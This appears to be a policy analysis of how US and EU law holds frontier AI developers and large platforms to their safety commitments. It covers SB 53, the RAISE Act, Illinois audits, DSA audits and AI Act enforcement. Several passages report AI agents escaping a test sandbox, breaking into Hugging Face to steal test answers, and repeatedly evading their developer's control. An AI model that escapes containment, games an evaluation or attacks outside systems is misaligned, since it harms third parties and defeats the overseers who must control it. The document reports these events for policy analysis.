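A developer could give notice of a weaker rule some months before it takes effect, and apply the old rule to any model already in testing. The X-ray company could still raise its limit from 5% to 12%, but the software that had just scored 11% would be held to the old limit and fail. Stricter rules could take effect at once, since delaying them would protect nobody. Some revisions, like Google DeepMind's, weaken some rules and tighten others, and the developer would have to separate the two kinds of change.

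A developer that changes its safety standards could publish a log with the old and new wording of every changed commitment and the evidence behind each change. It could also report how its current models score under both versions. If a model passes only the new version, readers will know to look closely at the reasons for the change. A log takes little work to produce, and a company that has learned something should be glad to explain it. But a log is not enough, because a clever company can find plausible reasons for almost any change.

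An outside reviewer with access to unpublished test results could find out whether the developer was about to cross the threshold it changed. The reviewer also needs a standard other than the developer's own framework, because otherwise the developer can turn a failure into a pass by rewriting the framework before the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies.

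Few developers have promised a review of this kind. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has committed to yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made no firm commitment to an independent audit. Under OpenAI's framework, a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them, which is a real but internal check.

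Under these conditions, a developer could still abandon a promise, but it would have to do so publicly and before it knew which model would benefit. That might deter a company that depends on its reputation for caution, but it would have much less effect on a company without one.

California law now penalizes developers that break their published frameworks. xAI (2025) states in the December version of its framework that the framework complies with this law, and that the company plans to "continuously review and adjust" the document. Penalties for broken promises make precise promises riskier. A developer can be shown to have broken a 5% limit if it reaches 11%, but probably not a commitment to "appropriate" accuracy. Unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, the developers with the most specific commitments will face the greatest legal risk.

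## What US law does when a frontier developer falls short

Suppose a frontier developer promises in its framework to test every new model for dangerous biological capability before staff use it, and then skips the test. Since 1 January 2026 this has probably been a violation of California law, where previously it would have been a broken promise that perhaps brought some bad publicity.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

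California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

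The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The X-ray company would almost certainly fall below both thresholds. Because the first threshold measures computation rather than ability, a developer with efficient methods could build a very capable model without crossing it. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

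SB 53 is about *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Within those subjects, developers choose their own rules. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require models to pass any particular test, so a vague or lenient framework can satisfy it. A developer can also change its framework without advance notice, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could apparently drop its biology test, give staff the model the next day and tell the public up to 30 days after the change.

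New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits, most of which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares.

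| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for safety staff | General state employment law | Special rules for safety staff |
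| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's special whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address it. If the company then dismisses the employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

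Outside evaluators are not on the list of people an employee can report to under these rules, so an engineer who told METR about a skipped biology test would have to look for protection elsewhere.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that 700 agents joined the attack.

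This looks like the sort of event that a law on AI incidents should bring to the government's attention. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California emergency office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

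Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each part of this fourth definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. It is even harder to establish whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because the exclusion covers a test designed to elicit deception and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

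Under any of these readings, a developer must know a good deal about an incident before it can tell whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, since governments want reports to find out how serious an incident was. They would make deception or loss of control enough on its own to require a report, and would let regulators revise the list of reportable incidents and demand further details. SB 53 requires a report to include little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The emergency office must keep these reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals.

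Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of the breakouts triggered California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so their 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report any sooner. OpenAI has since asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

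### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, according to the company's *Cyber Safety* page. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

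OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods, as Fortune also reported. OpenAI had published this interpretation in the model's safety report.

That timing makes the dispute hard to settle. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong if it was explaining what its framework had always meant, but if it was changing the rule, it owed the public a revised framework and a justification. An attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct, and OpenAI's ambiguous drafting would make this harder. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented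 its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has pursued the Hugging Face attack mostly under laws other than SB 53. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

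The state wants a court to order the defendants to change their conduct. The older laws allow such an order, but SB 53 does not; it provides for a civil penalty when a developer breaks its framework. The state is also asking for the return of money that people lost and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A claim of unfair competition can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still matter in the case.

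Many of the state's allegations are about broken standards. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

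No penalty under SB 53 has become public in the law's first eleven months. New York and Illinois cannot yet impose penalties because their laws have not taken effect.

### The Illinois audit

Both OpenAI disputes depend on what happened inside the company, which is hard for an attorney general to see. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification.

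From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old audit system.

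The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, take no copies and limit note-taking. These precautions are sensible for training secrets, but limits on note-taking may make it harder for the auditor to compare a test report with the logs.

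The auditor's report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and advice on how to improve
- an assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the audit staff, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
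- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every year, so the state will have a list of companies that must be audited and can see which reports are missing. This fixes the worst fault of New York City's law on hiring tools, under which nobody could tell whether an employer that had published no audit was required to have one.

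The redactions are a weakness because the state's enforcers automatically receive only the version from which the developer has removed sensitive material. They would have to use legal powers to get the rest, and California's experience with its subpoenas suggests this could take a while.

If an auditor finds that a developer skipped the biology test for its best model, the developer has to publish that finding, with its explanation and the auditor's advice, and the Attorney General learns of it. The developer does not have to withdraw the model or delay the next one, and it pays a penalty only if the Attorney General sues and wins. Members of the public cannot sue under the law. An annual audit may also come too late to affect the model it examines, because a developer can release several new models between audits.

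The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. A developer that never promised to run a biology test could skip it and still get a clean report. Google's privacy assessments for the FTC had the same defect.

### Auditing without agreed standards

Auditors of company accounts follow generally accepted auditing standards, which guide them on how to plan an audit, how much evidence to gather and when to qualify an opinion. No such standards exist for AI audits. Lawmakers who want rigorous AI audits may still require auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards. Careful firms might then refuse the work, while less careful ones could claim that their own practices are generally accepted.

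Auditors can disagree about what counts as substantial compliance. Suppose a developer promised to test 20 models before internal use and tested 19. One auditor might regard 95% as substantial, while another might fail the company because the untested model was its most capable. Without a common standard, neither auditor is clearly wrong, and the developer can hire the more lenient one again next year.

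A state could write the standard itself, but it would have to guess which tests will matter in two years. California considered creating a commission to do this but dropped it from SB 813. Auditors could instead borrow from an established field. Latham & Watkins suggest that firms with experience in cybersecurity or SOC 2 audits might develop the expertise over time. They also warn that these firms may know too little about AI safety, and that safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

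Illinois makes auditors disclose their methods, a modest but useful start. Once several reports are public, readers can compare what each auditor checked, and the better methods may become generally accepted in practice.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

The $1 million maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue just over $500 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue.

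A company that weighed only money would compare the expected penalty with what it gained by breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a test lets it release a model two weeks early, which raises its revenue by 1% during those two weeks, and that the state has a 30% chance of detecting the breach and winning the maximum penalty. All three figures are invented.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
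|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing two weeks early | About $190,000 | About $7.7 million |
| Expected penalty (30% of $1 million) | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The penalty is large enough to deter the smaller company but not the larger one. Better detection would not help much, because even if detection were certain, the $1 million penalty would be far below the larger company's $7.7 million gain. At a 30% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about $26 million to cancel that gain. If the same breach violated all three states' laws, the maximum penalties for a first violation would total $3 million, which is still too little.

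How a court counts violations could change the answer, because SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" without defining a violation. If a court treated each of 30 days of non-compliance as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million and the expected penalty $9 million, which is more than the gain. If it counted one release as one violation, the figures in the table would still apply. The count also matters in California's suit against OpenAI, where 4,000 violations at $2,500 each would total $10 million from one defendant.

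The sum also leaves out costs that may be larger than the penalty. Repeated violations can cost $3 million each in New York and Illinois, and a company with a record of them would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. Someone harmed by a model can't sue under the Illinois law, but might use a published audit finding as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. In *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, the company might have to produce the emails in which managers decided to skip the test.

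Bad publicity may well be the strongest of these deterrents. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack although the state saw no duty to report it, and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to fear headlines about a broken safety promise. But publicity is an unreliable punishment because it depends on how newsworthy the breach is. A skipped test that led to no visible harm might get only a day's attention in the trade press.

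A developer that honestly reports a deviation gives the Attorney General evidence against itself, while one that keeps poor records may escape penalties. If the penalty for failing to document a test is no higher than the penalty for failing it, keeping poor records can be cheaper.

### A withdrawal without a published standard

The harshest consequence a US frontier developer has faced came from export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than from any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this episode as part of a licensing system in practice.

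The system has little formal basis. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor lose two products may feel pressure to comply with such requests.

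The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned a tenth of it from two such models, it would lose about $104 million over those 19 days, which is over 100 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. So the federal government can quickly impose a consequence that a large developer would notice.

It did so without measuring the models against a published standard, so the episode is poor evidence that audits lead to accountability. Outsiders could not check whether the models had failed a reasonable test, or whether they had passed one by 1 July. Other developers could not learn which tests to run. A government could use the same power against a dangerous model or against a company it disliked, and outsiders might not be able to tell which it was doing. Somebody with power acted, which meets one of the five conditions, but nobody could see whether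 the earlier conditions held.

### Whether a failed audit should block a release

In the same month as the forced withdrawal, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a formal version of this power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it at length in its July analysis of SB 813. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies build them badly. He proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

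Amodei's proposal to let a regulator block releases is likely to deter developers better than fines would. A fine comes after the harm, and a large developer can afford it, while a blocked release takes away what the company hoped to gain by skipping the test. A public rule would also be fairer than a sudden export order, because developers could find out in advance what they had to do. The proposal is more credible because the regulator would constrain Amodei's own company, Anthropic, although a costly approval process might burden its smaller competitors more.

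Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024. The Assembly committee also quotes the company's view at the time that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective" yet. Anthropic wanted industry, government and academics to develop a testing system by trial and error first. That uncertainty is still the best argument for starting with disclosure, because AI evaluators know far less about how models fail than aircraft inspectors know about why wings fail, and models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

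Errors matter much more when a test decides whether a product can be sold. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and auditors fail 80% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. They would block 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. If a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, blocking 9 safe ones may be justified. But the other 2 dangerous models would reach the public with official approval, and their users might take fewer precautions. Governor Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024. In a message quoted by KQED, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

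Disclosure would give regulators evidence about which tests predict problems, and it needs fewer expert auditors. Its record so far is not encouraging, since California's disclosure law did not require a report of the best-known AI incident of its first year. A lower reporting threshold would fix that gap, but it would not help if a developer reported a serious danger and released the model anyway.

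Blocking releases also leaves a gap, since a check just before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike an aircraft, which does little damage in the factory, a frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. An AI regulator modeled on aviation regulators would therefore need some power over internal use, which would intrude much more on a company's research.

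Congress has several proposals before it. The draft Great American AI Act would rely on licensed IVOs. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a bill from six House members of both parties that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The same report covers the Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. If Congress accredited auditors but gave no one the power to halt a model, the fifth condition would be left to chance. Creating that power without an auditor could repeat the events of June.

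The two sides are closer than they look, because a government can block releases for some audit failures and not others. It could begin by blocking a release when the developer has skipped a test it promised or refused to let the auditor see the results. An auditor can establish either fact from records, without deciding how dangerous the model is. The government could later start blocking models for bad test results, one risk at a time, once evaluators have shown that independent teams testing the same model for that risk reach the same answer.

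## What the European Union does when audits fail or rules are broken

The largest online platforms in the European Union have had to undergo yearly audits since 2023, while the first audits of frontier developers in Illinois will not take place until 2028. The EU audits cover content moderation, advertising and recommendation algorithms more than chatbots, but they are the largest current test of whether compulsory audits lead to penalties. Since August 2026, the EU has also been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not an auditor has reported on them.

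### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok and Google Search, must pay for an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion may issue a "disclaimer" instead.

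A company whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to write an *audit implementation report*, which explains how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The company sends both reports to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and publishes them, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. On paper, this solves the main problem with New York's hiring law, because every report goes to a regulator that can penalize the company.

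The companies choose their auditors, and they mostly chose big accounting firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Terzis and colleagues had worried about the habits of these traditional auditors.

### Two rounds of opinions

The first audit reports came out in November 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative results for 18 of the 19 services, all except Wikipedia. A year later, 19 of the 23 services that published reports got a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission was investigating them on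 so many points. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to publish reports but had not done so by December 2025.

The overall opinions make the platforms look worse than they were, because one failed obligation is normally enough for a negative result. Suppose a platform has 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. It would pass all 50 only about 5% of the time. The opinions on single obligations were much better:

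| Opinion on a single obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which is one of the auditors, describes this as steady improvement. The percentages leave out obligations that received a disclaimer, meaning the auditor reached no conclusion. If an obligation got a negative opinion in 2024 and a disclaimer in 2025, the figures would improve even if the platform had changed nothing. The second round also included four services new to the audits.

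By the second round, many companies had added contact points for users and support in more languages, though often only halfway through the audited year. No auditor gave a negative opinion on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Platforms did worse on handling users' complaints and dealing with people who misuse their services. The hardest duty was telling people who report illegal content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. 43% of the second-round reports contained a negative opinion on this duty.

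It is hard to say how much of the improvement the auditors caused, because the Commission was investigating many of the same companies. There may have been no improvement on one of the most important subjects, threats to elections and public debate. Liberties, a civil-liberties organisation, compared the platforms' risk reports from both rounds and found no meaningful change in how they addressed these threats.

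The audit opinions are also an unreliable way to compare platforms. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion to having the highest share of them. This may partly be because its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG then counted each failed article as a negative opinion on every obligation in it.

### What the auditors checked

The DSA's most ambitious duty, and one of its vaguest, is to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked the risks to countermeasures.

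For example, a platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised the platforms to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not suggest that any particular feature had needed an assessment. To do that, the auditors would have had to decide what counts as critical. Like the DNA laboratories, the platforms largely set their own standard.

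DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. Albert adds that auditors described their methods and evidence so vaguely that outsiders could hardly judge them.

But the audits are better than the self-reporting that came before. Platforms had long published figures about their own conduct, and Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about those figures led to calls to verify them. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. The DSA Observatory also found some useful disclosures in them, including the benchmarks platforms used to measure their own compliance.

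The largest gaps in the audits are in areas the Commission is already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold their conclusions in many such cases. It says the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the systemic-risk duties.

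This practice is defensible because the Commission has stronger powers than an auditor and can investigate without a second opinion. But its investigations take years, and in the meantime nobody independent tells the public whether a platform is meeting the duties the Commission is most worried about.

### The fine on X

X, Elon Musk's social network, had a more outspoken auditor, FTI Consulting. FTI gave conclusions on subjects under investigation and was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but it could not produce the assessment.

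X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, legal uncertainty and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, whose audit covered August 2024 to June 2025, according to X's *Audit implementation report* (2025). BDO followed the industry's advice and withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. The DSA lets companies change auditors, and other EU rules require it, but here the change meant that the second report did not address the failures reported in the first.

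On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out three breaches: X's blue "verified" check marks deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted data.

An auditor and a regulator can treat the same facts differently, as they did with the archive. X argued in its defence that its auditor, FTI, had reached a positive conclusion on this duty. The Commission answered that an audit informs its work but does not bind it, and then used FTI's report against X. FTI had reported that it received only an error message when it tried to query the archive through its *API*, the connection that lets other software search it, and that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user". FTI recorded these two serious faults but still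 gave a positive conclusion, which would have misled anyone who read only that part of the report.

Most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The Commission ran its own tests of the archive and found that people could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. X also made users wait 200 seconds for a report that its systems could produce in 15. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a French institute, compared the archive with advertisements that 151 users in France had actually seen. Only 58% of a random sample of 250 of these advertisements appeared in the search results. The researcher had no contract with X and no right to see its internal documents.

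The audit did not start the case either. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. The audit ended more than six weeks later, on 26 August 2024, according to FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024).

By January 2026, the two rounds of audits had produced 37 negative results. According to KPMG, the Commission had by then sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, opened 15 investigations and concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes one settlement, in which TikTok promised, among other things, a better public archive of advertisements. The fine on X was the only one, and it was partly for a duty on which the auditor had reached a positive conclusion.

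Under the DSA, nothing happens automatically when a company ignores a published audit finding, though the finding can be useful evidence for a regulator. X openly rejected its auditor's findings on systemic risk, and the Commission was still investigating that part of the case when it fined X over the other parts. Many negative audit opinions don't warrant a fine. A company that was late in adding a contact form, for example, only needs to add one.

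### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models like those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing *systemic risk*, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

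These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and until then depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to its new model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic to let it examine Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would get access, if needed, once its enforcement powers took effect.

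They took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office.

| Power | AI Act article | What the Commission can do | Publicly reported use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Requests since 24 August |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
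| Fines | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself a ground for fining a developer. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

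The Commission's power to withdraw a model is like the one the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, but it has a firmer legal basis. The Commission would have to act under published rules, give the developer a chance to reply, and defend its decision in court if the developer challenged it. This process would probably take longer than an export order.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also made the Commission the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms, such as the AI features in Google Search. In October, the Commission published draft rules for these cases, described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain steps in an investigation would restart that period,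 up to a limit of ten years. That would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by prolonging a case.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's requirements for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

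A developer that signs the Code and keeps to it can use this as evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets fines. A developer that hasn't signed has to show in another way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions.

The Commission can still question, investigate and fine a developer that has signed the Code, because signing does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. If a developer signs and then skips a biology test it promised, for example, its signature is not a defence. Signing also doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits or exempt it from other laws.

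The Code goes further on outside evaluation than California or New York. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call, and could not find any who were qualified. The second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but a developer could abuse it by advertising the job on unattractive terms.

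The developer still chooses the evaluator, but signatories must give the AI Office a report on each such model, including the evaluators' findings, by the time they release the model. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. In Illinois, by contrast, the state will automatically receive only a redacted copy of the audit.

The AI Office still has to find out whether these reports are true. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

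### The Hugging Face incident in Europe

The new powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news site Yicai). But Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. Both accounts could be true if the blog post came first. The order matters because a regulator that learns of an attack when the public does can do little to limit the damage.

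California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to do so. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the attack was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. The difficulty is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters stresses this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and says the model that escaped was unreleased. The exemption would be a weaker defence if a model already on sale in Europe had also taken part.

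The exemption sensibly lets a laboratory try out an idea without first preparing a file for the regulator. It is harder to justify once a model has left the laboratory and broken into another company's computers, since the victim is harmed whether or not the model is for sale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act covers such failures.

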